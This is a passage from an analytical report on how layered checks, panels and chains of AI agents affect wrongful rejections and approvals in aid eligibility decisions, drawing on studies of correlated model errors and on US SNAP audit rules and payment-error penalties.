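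For *n* scores, the same reasoning gives the effective number of votes, which is the number of independent scores whose average would be equally reliable:

effective votes = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

| Scores averaged | Effective votes at *r* = 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 2.1 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 |

However many checks are added, they are worth at most 1/*r* independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026) applies the formula for effective votes to nine language models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Adding voters also has a limited benefit when the votes are yes-or-no. In Li and Hai's model, if each agent is right 80 percent of the time and the agents' underlying scores have a correlation of 0.5, a majority vote is wrong in about 12 percent of cases even with an unlimited number of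 agents.

The formula covers only the part of the error that varies from one household to the next around an average of zero. Averaging does not reduce a bias that both scores share. If two models each overestimate the income of poor families with electricity by 20 percent, so does their average. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, points out that when its members share a bias, a larger panel can become more consistent while staying almost as biased as one member. An agency could therefore mistake close agreement between scores for accuracy.

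Averaging still has an advantage over a series of vetoes, because a high score from one layer can make up for a low score from another. Arbuzov simulated employers that either averaged three interviewers' scores or gave each interviewer a veto. Averaging led to slightly better hires, since with vetoes each applicant's result in effect depends on the lowest of the three scores. But averaging required three interviews per applicant, while vetoes required about 1.45.

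### Layers that remove and layers that restore

A fraud check that examines only approved households can remove people from the list but can't add anyone, so it can't lower false rejection, whatever its accuracy or its correlation with earlier layers. The formula in the Indonesian hybrid had the same limit because it could only remove households. An appeal that examines only rejected households can restore people but can't lower false approval.

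The order of the layers therefore matters even when the checks stay the same. With three independent checks from the example, an agency could require approval from two and then let the third review everyone they rejected, or it could accept approval from either of two and then give the third a veto.

| Last layer | False rejection | False approval |
|---|---|---|
| Restores households | 4.2% | 23.2% |
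| Removes households | 16.9% | 7.2% |

The first row assumes that every rejected household gets a review. If only 30 percent of them appeal, the false rejection rate is 20.7 percent, much closer to the 27.8 percent without any appeals. An agency can avoid this by automatically reviewing every rejected case.

Correlation also weakens a review meant to restore households that were wrongly rejected. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how a second test that tends to agree with the first becomes less sensitive among the people the first test missed. In the example, an independent review would approve 85 percent of the eligible households that a single check had wrongly rejected. A review correlated with that check at 0.4 would approve 51 percent. South Africa's appeal tribunal, which checked the same databases again, probably did worse than that for applicants with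 outdated records.

### Who gets the freed place

All these calculations assume that the programme pays everyone who passes. If more households pass than the programme has places for, a second check can lower the exclusion error.

Suppose the programme has 2,000 places and draws lots when too many households pass.

| Rule | Households approved | Exclusion error if everyone approved is paid | Exclusion error with 2,000 places |
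|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 3,300 | 15% | 48% |
| Two in a row, independent | 1,765 | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Two in a row, correlation 0.4 | 2,379 | 22.7% | 35% |
| Two of three, independent | 2,711 | 6.1% | 31% |

With one check, 1,600 ineligible households enter the lottery and take almost half the places. A second check removes most of them, which helps the remaining eligible households more than it hurts those it wrongly rejects. Correlation reduced exclusion when everyone who passed got paid, but with fixed places it raises exclusion from 27.8 to 35 percent because more ineligible households stay in the lottery.

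Two independent checks also leave 235 places empty, even though they reject 555 eligible households. A fixed pass mark often leaves places empty when an agency misjudges its applicants. In one of Arbuzov's simulations, 100 candidates competed for 10 places. Choosing the top 10 achieved 96 percent of the quality of a perfect selection, even as candidate quality drifted. A pass mark set in advance achieved between 64 and 85 percent, mostly because places went unfilled.

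If the checks produce scores, an agency with few places can tighten one cut-off instead of adding a second check. *Dynamic screening* (2022) proves that when places are scarce enough, one strict cut-off can select better candidates than two successive cut-offs applied to equally noisy scores, and that two can do better when places are plentiful. The proofs depend on how strict the two cut-offs are relative to each other, so an agency would have to simulate its own cut-offs to learn whether one or two would work better.

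### When a later layer receives only a summary

Sah and Stiglitz assumed that members of an organisation pass on only a yes or a no, because sharing everything they know would take too many resources. AI agents usually pass on more, often a short summary of the case, but the next agent may be unable to tell what the summary leaves out.

Elena, the house cleaner who lost two clients, might have been eligible under a clause about lost work. If the first agent reports only that her average income was $1,017 and the limit is $1,000, a second agent will do the arithmetic correctly and confirm the refusal without learning that the clause might apply.

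Two otherwise independent checks can share mistakes if the second relies on a summary from the first. Suppose half of the first check's wrong approvals come from facts it misread and passed on, and the second check can't detect those errors. Out of every 100 ineligible households, 10 get through both checks this way. Another 10 get past the first check for other reasons, and the second wrongly approves 2 of them. The false approval rate is then 12 percent, the same as with a correlation of 0.5, compared with 4 percent if the checks were independent. A better model in the second check could reduce the rate to 10 percent at most, while giving that check the original payslip could reduce it much further.

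Losses also build up over several handoffs. If each summary keeps the decisive fact 90 percent of the time, three summaries in a row keep it 73 percent of the time. Sending the full file can cause errors too, and *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the two problems in a mathematical model. Each handoff loses information, while a single agent makes more errors as the material it has to work through grows. Splitting the work helps only when it prevents more loss from those errors than the handoffs add.

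Summarizing votes by group can reverse the result. For example, nine agents might vote on a household in three groups of three. All three agents in the first group approve, but only one agent approves in each of the other groups. Five of the nine agents approve, so a simple majority would accept the household. If each group reports only its verdict, the final layer receives one approval and two rejections, and refuses. Krishnamaneni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, shows that passing on each group's vote count preserves the overall majority, though this can't correct the result if the agents in that majority relied on the same faulty evidence.

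### How to read a pipeline diagram

**A later layer can correct an earlier layer's mistake only if it receives the case, has better evidence than the earlier layer used, and has the power to reverse the result.** Eligible households that were rejected and ineligible households that were approved often take different routes through the layers, so the analysis should trace each type of error separately. If no route leads from rejection to a layer that can restore the household, every further check can only keep the number of wrongly rejected households the same or increase it. In a programme with a fixed number of places, the analysis should also establish who gets the place when a household drops out.

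## Experiments with chains and panels of AI agents

The arithmetic of layered checks doesn't show how often different models make the same mistake, or what an agent does with a mistake that another agent passes to it. Researchers have measured both in experiments, but with exam questions, product descriptions and company accounts rather than aid applications.

### How often models share mistakes

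Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a public set of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. In a second comparison, of 349 models on a leaderboard with more options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

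Choosing models from different companies helped only a little. On the first leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers over 13 points more often. A Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to over 99 percent of the questions both got wrong.

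The researchers did not establish why accurate models share more of their mistakes, but they point to evidence that different models represent language internally in similar ways. Alternatively, accurate models may avoid the simple mistakes that vary from model to model, so their remaining errors come from questions with a plausible wrong option or a faulty answer key. In either case, an agency that replaces two mediocre checkers with two excellent ones should expect fewer mistakes, but a larger share made by both checkers.

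These percentages are not error correlations. An eligibility decision is a yes or a no, so two agents that are both wrong about a household always give the same answer. The important measure is how often they are wrong about the same households.

Kohli measured this kind of overlap with nine models from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

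The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. A majority vote of independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Giving more weight to the better models barely helped, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

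The correlation also depended on the correct answer. It was 0.48 for sentences that contradicted each other and about 0.34 for those that were unrelated. It could therefore also differ between eligible and ineligible households, as Li and Hai's model allows.

Panels of ten people did better in the same study. Their ten votes were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three sets of questions. But the comparison favours people because their own majority defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them shared would not have been counted as a mistake.

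Larger panels don't solve the problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 models on similar tasks supplied only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes.

### When a panel helps

A test at Amazon more closely resembled checking an application against its documents. Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *SynthAVE*, gave seven models three different prompts each, making 21 judges. The judges read 12,726 product descriptions and decided whether the text supported a stated fact, such as that a laptop stand was silver. They could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown".

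The 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones, a result similar to Kohli's for nine judges. Errors correlated at 0.53 when the same model used two different prompts and at 0.34 when the judges were different models. Mixing models therefore helped more than rewording the prompt. Three different models with one prompt averaged 91.8 percent accuracy, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts and 88.0 percent for a single judge.

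In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, a second independent check stopped 1,280 wrong approvals. With these correlations, a second check by a different model would stop about 840, and one by the same model with a new prompt would stop about 600. Different models that read the same file still lack the separate knowledge that Niger's village committees had.

Results on Colombian law are less encouraging and more relevant to eligibility rules. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but the majority often did not. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

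| Task | Panel | Accuracy of the majority | Accuracy of the best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences | 9 models | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Facts in product descriptions | 7 models with 3 prompts each | 95.2% | 92.1% |
| Colombian law | 15 models | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The product panel's lead may be smaller than it looks. For 89 percent of the products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted a label as correct because the majority agreed with the program that generated it. An expert audited 400 of these labels and rejected 3 percent, which suggests the panel's true accuracy is about two points lower. Still, a panel can protect an agency that doesn't know which model is best. Finding the best one would require a set of cases with known answers.

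In more than a third of the panel's mistakes, the majority accepted a claim that the text did not support. For example, one description of a wall clock did not mention an alarm, and the majority accepted the statement that the clock had none. Agents would make the same kind of mistake if they took the missing September record for Elena, the house cleaner, to mean that she earned nothing that month.

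*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models' estimates of unknown quantities cluster toward the middle, and that their shared errors limit the gain from averaging. If agents do the same when they estimate consumption, averaging their estimates will not remove the bias against the poorest families that a proxy means test already has.

Models that share judgements can also lead several organisations to reject the same person. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, so 20 percent is not an error rate. But the result suggests that a family wrongly rejected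 by one aid programme's agent could also have a worse than average chance with the next programme's agent.

### Errors passed down a chain

In a chain, each agent works from what the previous one wrote. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that wrote reports on company finances. The first took figures from official filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, and the third turned these into prose. The fourth reviewed the report for consistency but could not see the filings.

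After the first stage, the researchers altered 346 figures, changing amounts of money by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They then checked every stage for these errors with GPT-4o, which searched for suspicious claims without seeing the filings, and with a simple program that compared the numbers with the correct ones.

| Text examined | Errors found by GPT-4o | Errors found by the program |
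|---|---|---|
| First agent's figures | 72% | 92% |
| Second agent's calculations | 60% | 73% |
| Third agent's prose | 53% | 65% |
| Fourth agent's reviewed report | 51% | 67% |

The errors became harder to find because they changed form. A false cost of $71.2 billion became an 8.3 percent increase and then a sentence about the company's difficulties. In a benefit office, a misread payslip could become a monthly average and then a statement that the family's income is too high.

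Believable errors were the hardest to catch. Several models that the researchers tested on the first agent's figures found 71 to 98 percent of the altered percentages, which were often absurd, but only 49 to 86 percent of the altered amounts of money. This matters for aid selection because a misread payslip will usually produce a believable income.

A second experiment tested where to put the checks. Without checks, 61 percent of the planted errors remained in the final report. A check at the end reduced this to 58 percent, while checks at every handover reduced it to 16 percent. The check at the first handover caught 75 percent of the errors, and all three checks together caught 77 percent.

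The comparison exaggerates the importance of timing because the check at the end could flag an error but, like the second model in Kenya's two-step redesign, could not undo an earlier mistake. An end check that could send the report back might have done much better. The checks were also done by a program that compared figures with correct ones, not by AI agents, so the experiment supports early comparison with original documents more than adding another agent.

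Even when a check caught a wrong figure, the next agent removed it without putting in the right one about a third of the time. In an aid application, this would leave the applicant's income missing instead of wrong.

These experiments used old models, with GPT-4o-mini (2024) in the first chain and Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) in the second. A newer model, Qwen3.5, found 87 percent of the planted errors in the first agent's figures, while GPT-4o found 72 percent. Current models would probably catch more, but a reviewer without the filings still can't tell whether a believable number is correct.

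### What an agent does with a wrong message

Access to the original evidence may not stop an agent from repeating another agent's error. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) describes agents that had enough evidence to answer correctly but adopted another agent's wrong answer. Even agents that reasoned step by step sometimes cited the right evidence and then accepted the wrong conclusion. A benefit agency could guard against this by having the second agent reach its own decision before it sees the first agent's.

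*Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes when one agent passes an answer to another: the receiving agent repeats an error, corrects it, or replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. An agency that counts only corrections will overestimate the value of a second agent.

To measure whether each agent amplifies or corrects errors, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the same tasks with and without a planted error. Another model scored how much each agent's input and output had changed between the two runs. For a single kind of error, the idea reduces to:

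change in output = *m* × change in input

An agent shrinks the error if its *m* is below 1 and enlarges it if *m* is above 1. In a chain, these values multiply, so if three agents had values of 0.5, 1.2 and 0.8, about 48 percent of the original error would reach the end. The full method tracks four kinds of error and allows one kind to turn into another. Its predictions of how strongly whole systems would react correlated at 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a method that ignored the individual agents.

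The same experiments compared an error that reached one agent with an error that reached all of them. The agents answered questions that required facts from several documents, working in six arrangements that included chains, votes and debates. A false statement given to one agent lowered accuracy by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. When the statement was in the shared input, so that every agent reading that input received it, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points. The largest of the three models was the most accurate without planted errors, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when the shared input contained the false statement.

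This is the closest evidence on an important difference in benefit work, between one agent misreading a payslip, which resembles the first case, and every agent consulting the same outdated payroll record, which resembles the second. But all three models came from the Qwen family, so models from different developers might resist a shared error better.

### Agents that check their own work

Agencies could also ask an agent to check its own decision, which is cheaper than adding a second agent. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied ten agents that solved tasks by typing commands into a computer. The researchers found the point where each agent first produced a complete solution, tested that solution, and compared the result with the agent's own check.

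The agents almost always checked their work. They detected 61 percent of their wrong solutions and repaired 49 percent of those, so they fixed roughly three in ten wrong solutions. They were right 93 percent of the time when they reported an error, but only 52 percent of the solutions in which they found no error were correct.

That last figure is low partly because the tasks were hard. The published rates imply that only about 31 percent of first solutions were right, so the checks had many wrong ones to miss. If 90 percent of an agency's first decisions were right and its checks were equally sensitive, a decision that the checks didn't flag would be right about 95 percent of the time. The agency would still miss nearly four in ten of its wrong decisions.

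Self-checking may also work less well on aid applications than on command-line tasks, where an agent can run its program and see it fail. An agent reviewing an application can repeat the arithmetic and reread the documents, but it gets no such signal when it wrongly rejects a family.

### What the figures 17.2 and 4.4 measure

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising several agents. They tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and task, and gave each arrangement the same computing budget. They report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and by 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

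These factors don't mean that the systems made 17.2 or 4.4 times as many wrong decisions. They estimate how much extra work failures of coordination caused, based on the text that the agents produced along the way. The study also defines a simpler measure, the failure rate of several agents divided by that of one agent, and puts it at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates imply slightly lower ratios:

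| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Extra-work factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Separate agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Agents with a coordinator | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Coordinator and debate | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

A single agent failed on 53.4 percent of the tasks, so no arrangement of agents could have failed twice as often. The extra-work factor had no significant direct relationship with success after the researchers accounted for other features of the systems. The ratio of failures is more useful to a benefit agency than this factor.

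The separate agents are also not evidence of how a voting panel would perform, because the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a majority vote.

The effect of adding agents varied widely by task. On financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question, a coordinator raised success from 35 to 63 percent. On planning tasks, where each step depended on the last, success fell from 57 percent with one agent to 28 percent with a coordinator and 17 percent with separate agents. Extra agents tended to reduce success when a single agent already solved more than about 45 percent of the tasks. This was partly because the budget was fixed, so several agents had to share the computing that one agent would have had to itself. An agency that pays for more computing might see a smaller drop, but it should still compare any group of agents with one good agent.

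### Which errors layers should catch in aid selection

The agents in these experiments did not select aid recipients. The planted errors also differ from the main weakness of a proxy means test, which is that a proxy can misclassify a poor family even when everything in the file is accurate. An agent can discover a false figure by checking the original document, but ten agents can all apply a wrong proxy correctly and reject the same poor family.

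The evidence does support some predictions about what more layers would do, provided the agents follow the written rule:

| Error | Example | Expected effect of more layers |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | One agent adds up three payslips wrongly | Later agents often correct it if they have the payslips |
| Misread document | One agent reads $500 as $800 | Later agents often correct it, unless the document misleads them too |
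| Shared wrong record | The payroll register still lists a job that has ended | Most agents accept the record |
| Missing record | Nobody has a figure for September | Agents may fill the gap with the same assumption |
| Wrong proxy | A solid house hides a recent loss of income | Agents apply the rule correctly and the family gets nothing |

The predictions about slips, misread documents and shared records have the most support, because the chain experiments planted similar errors. The prediction about missing records is based mainly on cases like the wall clock. The prediction about proxies rests only on reasoning, because none of these experiments gave agents a wrong rule.

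To test all five, researchers could start with a new reference survey that no model has seen in training. For each family, they would assemble a file of questionnaire answers, payslips and register entries, and work out the right decision under a written rule. They would keep one copy of the file intact and put a single fault into each of the other copies. To test slips, they would alter the first agent's output instead of the file. They would not need to plant the wrong proxy, because the survey will show which poor families the rule misses.

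Five systems would then decide every case with the same computing budget: one agent, a chain that passes on summaries, a chain that passes on the whole file, a panel of copies of one model, and a panel of models from different developers. A sixth would have a second agent that can ask the family questions, with answers taken from the survey interview. Comparing it with the others would show whether new information helps more than additional agents do.

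At each handover, the researchers would record whether the receiving agent repeated the fault, corrected it or overturned a correct decision. They would use the intact files to measure how often agents introduce new errors. They would need to count wrong rejections and wrong approvals separately, and to calculate error correlations separately for eligible and ineligible families. With 400 families for each fault, the margin of error on each correction rate would be about 5 percentage points.

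If the predictions are right, the chain with the whole file will correct far more slips than outdated records, and the agent that can ask questions will do best when a record is missing. If panels of different models corrected outdated payroll records as often as slips, the prediction about shared data would be wrong. When the rule uses the wrong proxy, exclusion error measured against consumption should stay about the same however many agents apply the rule. A clear fall would mean that the agents were using something in the file that the rule ignores, and the researchers would have to find out whether the agents were still following the rule.

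## Audits that find wrong selections and wrong rejections

An agency can learn what to expect from a system by testing it on files with planted faults before relying on it. Once real families depend on the decisions, the agency needs audits. The errors auditors can find depend on whose cases they sample and what evidence they compare with each decision.

| Cases sampled | Evidence for comparison | Errors auditors can find | Errors they miss |
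|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients | New interviews and documents | Wrong amounts and wrong approvals | Every wrong rejection |
| Rejected applicants | The agency's own file | Misapplied rules and faulty notices | Mistakes in the file itself |
| Rejected applicants | New interviews and documents | False denials | Eligible people who never applied |
| The whole population | A reference survey | Exclusion and inclusion errors of every kind | Usually, the step that caused them |
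| People who complain | Whatever they can prove | Errors that people notice and contest | Errors that nobody contests |
| Invented applicants | An answer worked out in advance | Faults in how the pipeline handles a case | Faults that no tester thought of |

SNAP, the US food aid programme, audits both recipients and rejected applicants, but a new law ties a large financial penalty to the results of only one of these audits.

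### Two audits of American food aid

States run SNAP, and federal rules require each of them to review two random samples every year, one of households that receive benefits and one of decisions to deny, suspend or end benefits. eCFR's *Sampling*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets the minimum sizes. A large state must review at least 2,400 households and 800 decisions, or 1,020 and 680 if it agrees not to dispute its results on the grounds that the samples were smaller.

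For the recipients, state auditors reread the file, interview the household again and collect new evidence about its circumstances. They then work out what the household should have received. The result is the payment error rate:

payment error rate = (dollars overpaid + dollars underpaid) ÷ total benefits paid

Suppose a state pays 100 households $20,000 in total, but overpays six of them by $100 each and underpays another six by $100 each. The total is correct, but the payment error rate is 6 percent because it counts both overpayments and underpayments. (Auditors ignore small errors, which in fiscal 2024 were those of $56 or less.) The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reported a national rate of 10.62 percent, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal 2025.

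This figure differs from an inclusion error because it measures dollars rather than households and includes money that eligible families should have received but did not. Since 2022, auditors have also counted the whole benefit as an overpayment when an office makes certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and got the right amount, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*.

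If the state in the example had also turned away 50 eligible families, its payment error rate would still be 6 percent. Those mistakes can appear only in the case and procedural error rate, the share of denials, suspensions and terminations in which auditors find at least one fault. For fiscal 2024, USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) gives a national rate of 43.81 percent and state rates from 7.07 percent in South Dakota to 82.30 percent in Georgia.

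It is easy to misread this as the share of eligible people whom states wrongly refused. FRAC (2026), an anti-hunger group, wrote that in the 14 states with rates above 50, more than half of eligible applicants and participants had wrongly lost or been refused benefits. The rate doesn't show that. It is a share of all negative decisions, including correct ones about ineligible people, and many of the faults concern a letter or a deadline. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* breaks down the results for fiscal 2023, when the overall rate was 44.5 percent:

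| Fault | Share of negative decisions |
|---|---|
| The decision itself was inaccurate | 17% |
| The notice was inaccurate | 18% |
| The notice was not specific, clear or understandable | 15% |
| The state acted late | 13% |
| The state sent no notice | 7% |

Some cases had several faults. A late letter can harm a family, for example by leaving too little time to appeal, but it doesn't mean that the family was eligible.

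Even the 17 percent is only a rough guide to false denials. Under eCFR's *Review of negative cases*, auditors check whether the state's stated reason was correct, so they would count an error if an office wrongly refused a family for excess income, even if the family failed some other rule. They can also miss false denials, because they work mainly from the case file and may contact the household when the documents don't settle the matter. If the file shows that an applicant missed an interview, the denial can pass as correct even if the applicant was eligible and couldn't get through on the phone.

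The sample also leaves out people who withdrew their applications and households whose certification period expired. The second exclusion could hide many losses of benefits. Among people who lost benefits because of trouble with recertification, 32 percent said the state had not sent them a notice, according to *SNAP Experiences Summary* (2025).

### A charge for one kind of error

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. A budget law passed in 2025 will make states pay part of it if their payment error rate is 6 percent or more. Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Reports a Farm Bill That Would Delay Onset of States* (2026) gives the schedule:

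| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The charges start in October 2027, or up to two years later for states with rates of at least 13.33 percent. On 6 December 2026, congressional negotiators proposed postponing the charges for every state until fiscal 2030, according to *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026). Congress would still have to pass the bill.

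A state that pays out $1 billion a year would save $50 million by moving from just above 6 percent to just below it, but would save nothing by reducing false denials. States with an above-average case and procedural error rate must submit a plan to improve, but in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses for low rates, FRAC notes.

A state can lower its payment error rate without paying anyone more accurately. Suppose it has 10,000 recipient households with equal benefits. Errors amount to 30 percent of benefits for the 1,000 households whose earnings change every month and 4 percent for the other 9,000, so the overall rate is 6.6 percent. If the state demands so many payslips that half the households with irregular earnings drop out, the rate falls to 5.4 percent and the state avoids the charge, even though all 500 households that dropped out may have been eligible.

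*Why Congress Shouldn't Change SNAP's New Payment Error Approach* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, defends the charge by arguing that errors also hurt poor households. States must try to recover overpayments, sometimes by cutting a family's later benefits, although they eventually get back less than 20 percent. This is a fair reason to penalise overpayments, but it doesn't explain why a state should pay nothing for wrongly refusing the same family.

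### Has the charge reduced the caseload?

*SNAP tracker map shows states where most people lost food assistance* (Blake, 2026) reports that the number of people on SNAP fell by 5.7 million, or nearly 14 percent, between July 2025 and August 2026. It fell in every state except Wisconsin. *Enrollment in SNAP grocery aid is dropping faster than expected* (PBS News, 2026) connects the decline with work requirements and other restrictions in the same law.

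The cost charge may also be responsible. The Congressional Budget Office had expected average participation to fall by 2.8 million in fiscal 2026, assuming the charge would have no effect before 2028, but the fall was on track to reach about 4.5 million. In *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses*, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group that wants the charge delayed, calls the charge the most likely reason for the difference. It reports that states have already added paperwork, and that about 2 million children lost aid although the law's eligibility restrictions did not target them.

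AEI takes the opposite side on the policy but agrees that states have begun tightening their procedures in response, so the charge has probably had some effect. The gap of 1.7 million people is a poor measure of that effect, because the forecasters may have underestimated the impact of the work requirements.

Those requirements also create paperwork. *SNAP Work Requirements, Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Cook, Cox and East, 2026) used the exemption for people aged 50 and over and periods with waivers to show that work requirements significantly increased procedural denials, which are refusals for reasons such as a missing document or a missed interview. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, the denial rate in the state studied was 65 percent with the requirements in effect and 60 percent without them. Children may also lose food aid when a parent can't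 complete the paperwork, even though no new rule applies to the children.

A more convincing test would compare states with different incentives. A state well below 6 percent has little to gain from extra checks, while a state at 6.5 percent could avoid the entire charge. If caseloads fell equally in both kinds of state under similar work requirements, the charge would be a weak explanation for the decline.

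The audits can't settle the matter yet because the fiscal 2025 payment error rates mostly reflect practice before the law, according to APHSA (2026), which represents state human services agencies. Later case and procedural error rates may not settle it either. If stricter paperwork makes more eligible people miss a step, auditors can classify their denials as valid as long as the files record the missed step correctly.

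### AI review before payment

States are also trying to meet the target by using software to look for mistakes before they pay. Michigan's AI tool did 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in possible errors, Blake reports, or about $9 per review. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated three ways of directing such reviews. An experienced worker checks a colleague's provisional decision before the state pays. With risk scores, a statistical model ranks cases by their chance of containing an error, and the reviewer searches selected parts of the riskiest ones, such as earned income. With AI flags, a language model would compare the documents with the caseworker's entries and the rules, and flag particular discrepancies. In the combined version, the reviewer checks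 the flags first, in order of risk, and then searches cases without flags.

The simulation used fiscal 2024 audit records, in which auditors had already identified the errors. No language model read any files, so Chohlas-Wood created artificial AI flags by randomly leaving out some of the errors that an AI might detect and adding some false alarms. The risk model was trained on audits from the two previous years.

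| Assumption | Search guided by risk scores | Check of an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 10 minutes for each part of a case | 5 minutes for each flag |
| Chance that the reviewer corrects an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Share of detectable errors that get a flag | Not applicable | 80% |
| Share of flags that point to a real error | Not applicable | 80% |

Of the 48 mainland states and the District of Columbia, 27 started with a simulated error rate of 6 percent or more. The combined method brought 26 of them below that level, compared with 25 for risk scores alone and 19 for AI flags alone. Where both the combined method and risk scores alone succeeded, risk scores typically took about seven times as much staff time.

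Much of this advantage follows from the assumptions. Checking a flag produces 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 corrections on average, so one correction takes about 8 minutes. If one in five places that a reviewer searches without a flag contains an error, each search produces 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 corrections on average, and one correction takes 100 minutes.

Chohlas-Wood changed the assumptions one at a time, and the combined method remained cheaper in most places:

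| Change to the simulation | Typical cost of risk scores alone, relative to the combined method |
|---|---|
| None | About 7 times |
| A flag takes 10 minutes to check | 4.2 times |
| A search takes 5 minutes | 3.5 times |
| Risk scores reveal exactly which cases contain an error | 3.0 times |
| A search succeeds 80% of the time | 2.8 times |

The simulation seems to allow more time than a search needs. It allows 20 minutes to check earned and unearned income together, but experienced staff took less than 5 minutes in a real state's trial that the paper cites. Quick searches may find fewer errors, but a state whose staff work that fast should not expect a sevenfold saving. The calculation also leaves out the cost of building and installing the AI.

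The simulated AI can't detect a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it. Reviewers therefore could not get Massachusetts below 6 percent by checking AI flags alone, however many they checked. Flags alone were enough in all 27 places when Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI could also detect unreported information, but in 14 when he limited it to errors of policy, data entry and calculation. Real results will depend heavily on whether the system can consult outside records.

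A larger limitation for studying wrong rejections is that every household in the data was receiving aid. The public records also leave out recipients whom auditors found to be ineligible. The simulation therefore covers only whether eligible families are paid the right amount, and as the paper acknowledges, it can't show whether AI review would prevent false denials or cause more of them. States could use the same kind of tool to review refusals. A caseworker who overlooks a rent receipt may underpay one family and reject another, and software that compares the documents with the decision could in principle catch both mistakes.

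### Re-examining rejected applicants at random

An agency can estimate how many eligible families it has turned away by investigating a random sample of its rejections with new evidence. Suppose a programme rejected 8,000 of 10,000 applicants. Auditors interview 400 of the rejected families, chosen at random, and find that 45, or 11.25 percent, were eligible. Applying that rate to all 8,000 gives an estimate of 900 eligible families rejected.

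Another random sample might have contained 38 eligible families, or 52. The usual 95 percent margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.1125 × 0.8875 ÷ 400) ≈ 3.1 percentage points

The auditors can therefore estimate that between about 650 and 1,150 families were wrongly rejected. Investigating all 2,000 recipients instead would have taken five times the effort and revealed none of the 900 wrong rejections.

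Auditors need a sample of recipients to calculate the exclusion error, because it is a share of all eligible families, including those the programme selected. If 1,100 of the 2,000 recipients were eligible and the programme rejected another 900 eligible applicants, it missed 900 of 2,000 eligible applicants, or 45 percent.

Applications for SNAP in Los Angeles show why the auditors should interview people and not just read their files. In 2018 and 2019, the county approved 43.5 percent of applications and denied 33.7 percent because of missed interviews, according to NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. The county found only 6.5 percent ineligible. An auditor with only the files could confirm that people had missed their interviews but could not tell how many of them qualified.

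In an experiment with 65,000 applicants, reported in *Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials*, Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues (2023) let some people start the interview themselves at a time that suited them. This raised approvals by six percentage points, so roughly six in every hundred applicants met the county's own rules but would have been denied under the usual procedure. If all of them would otherwise have missed an interview, they made up about 18 percent of the people denied for missing one.

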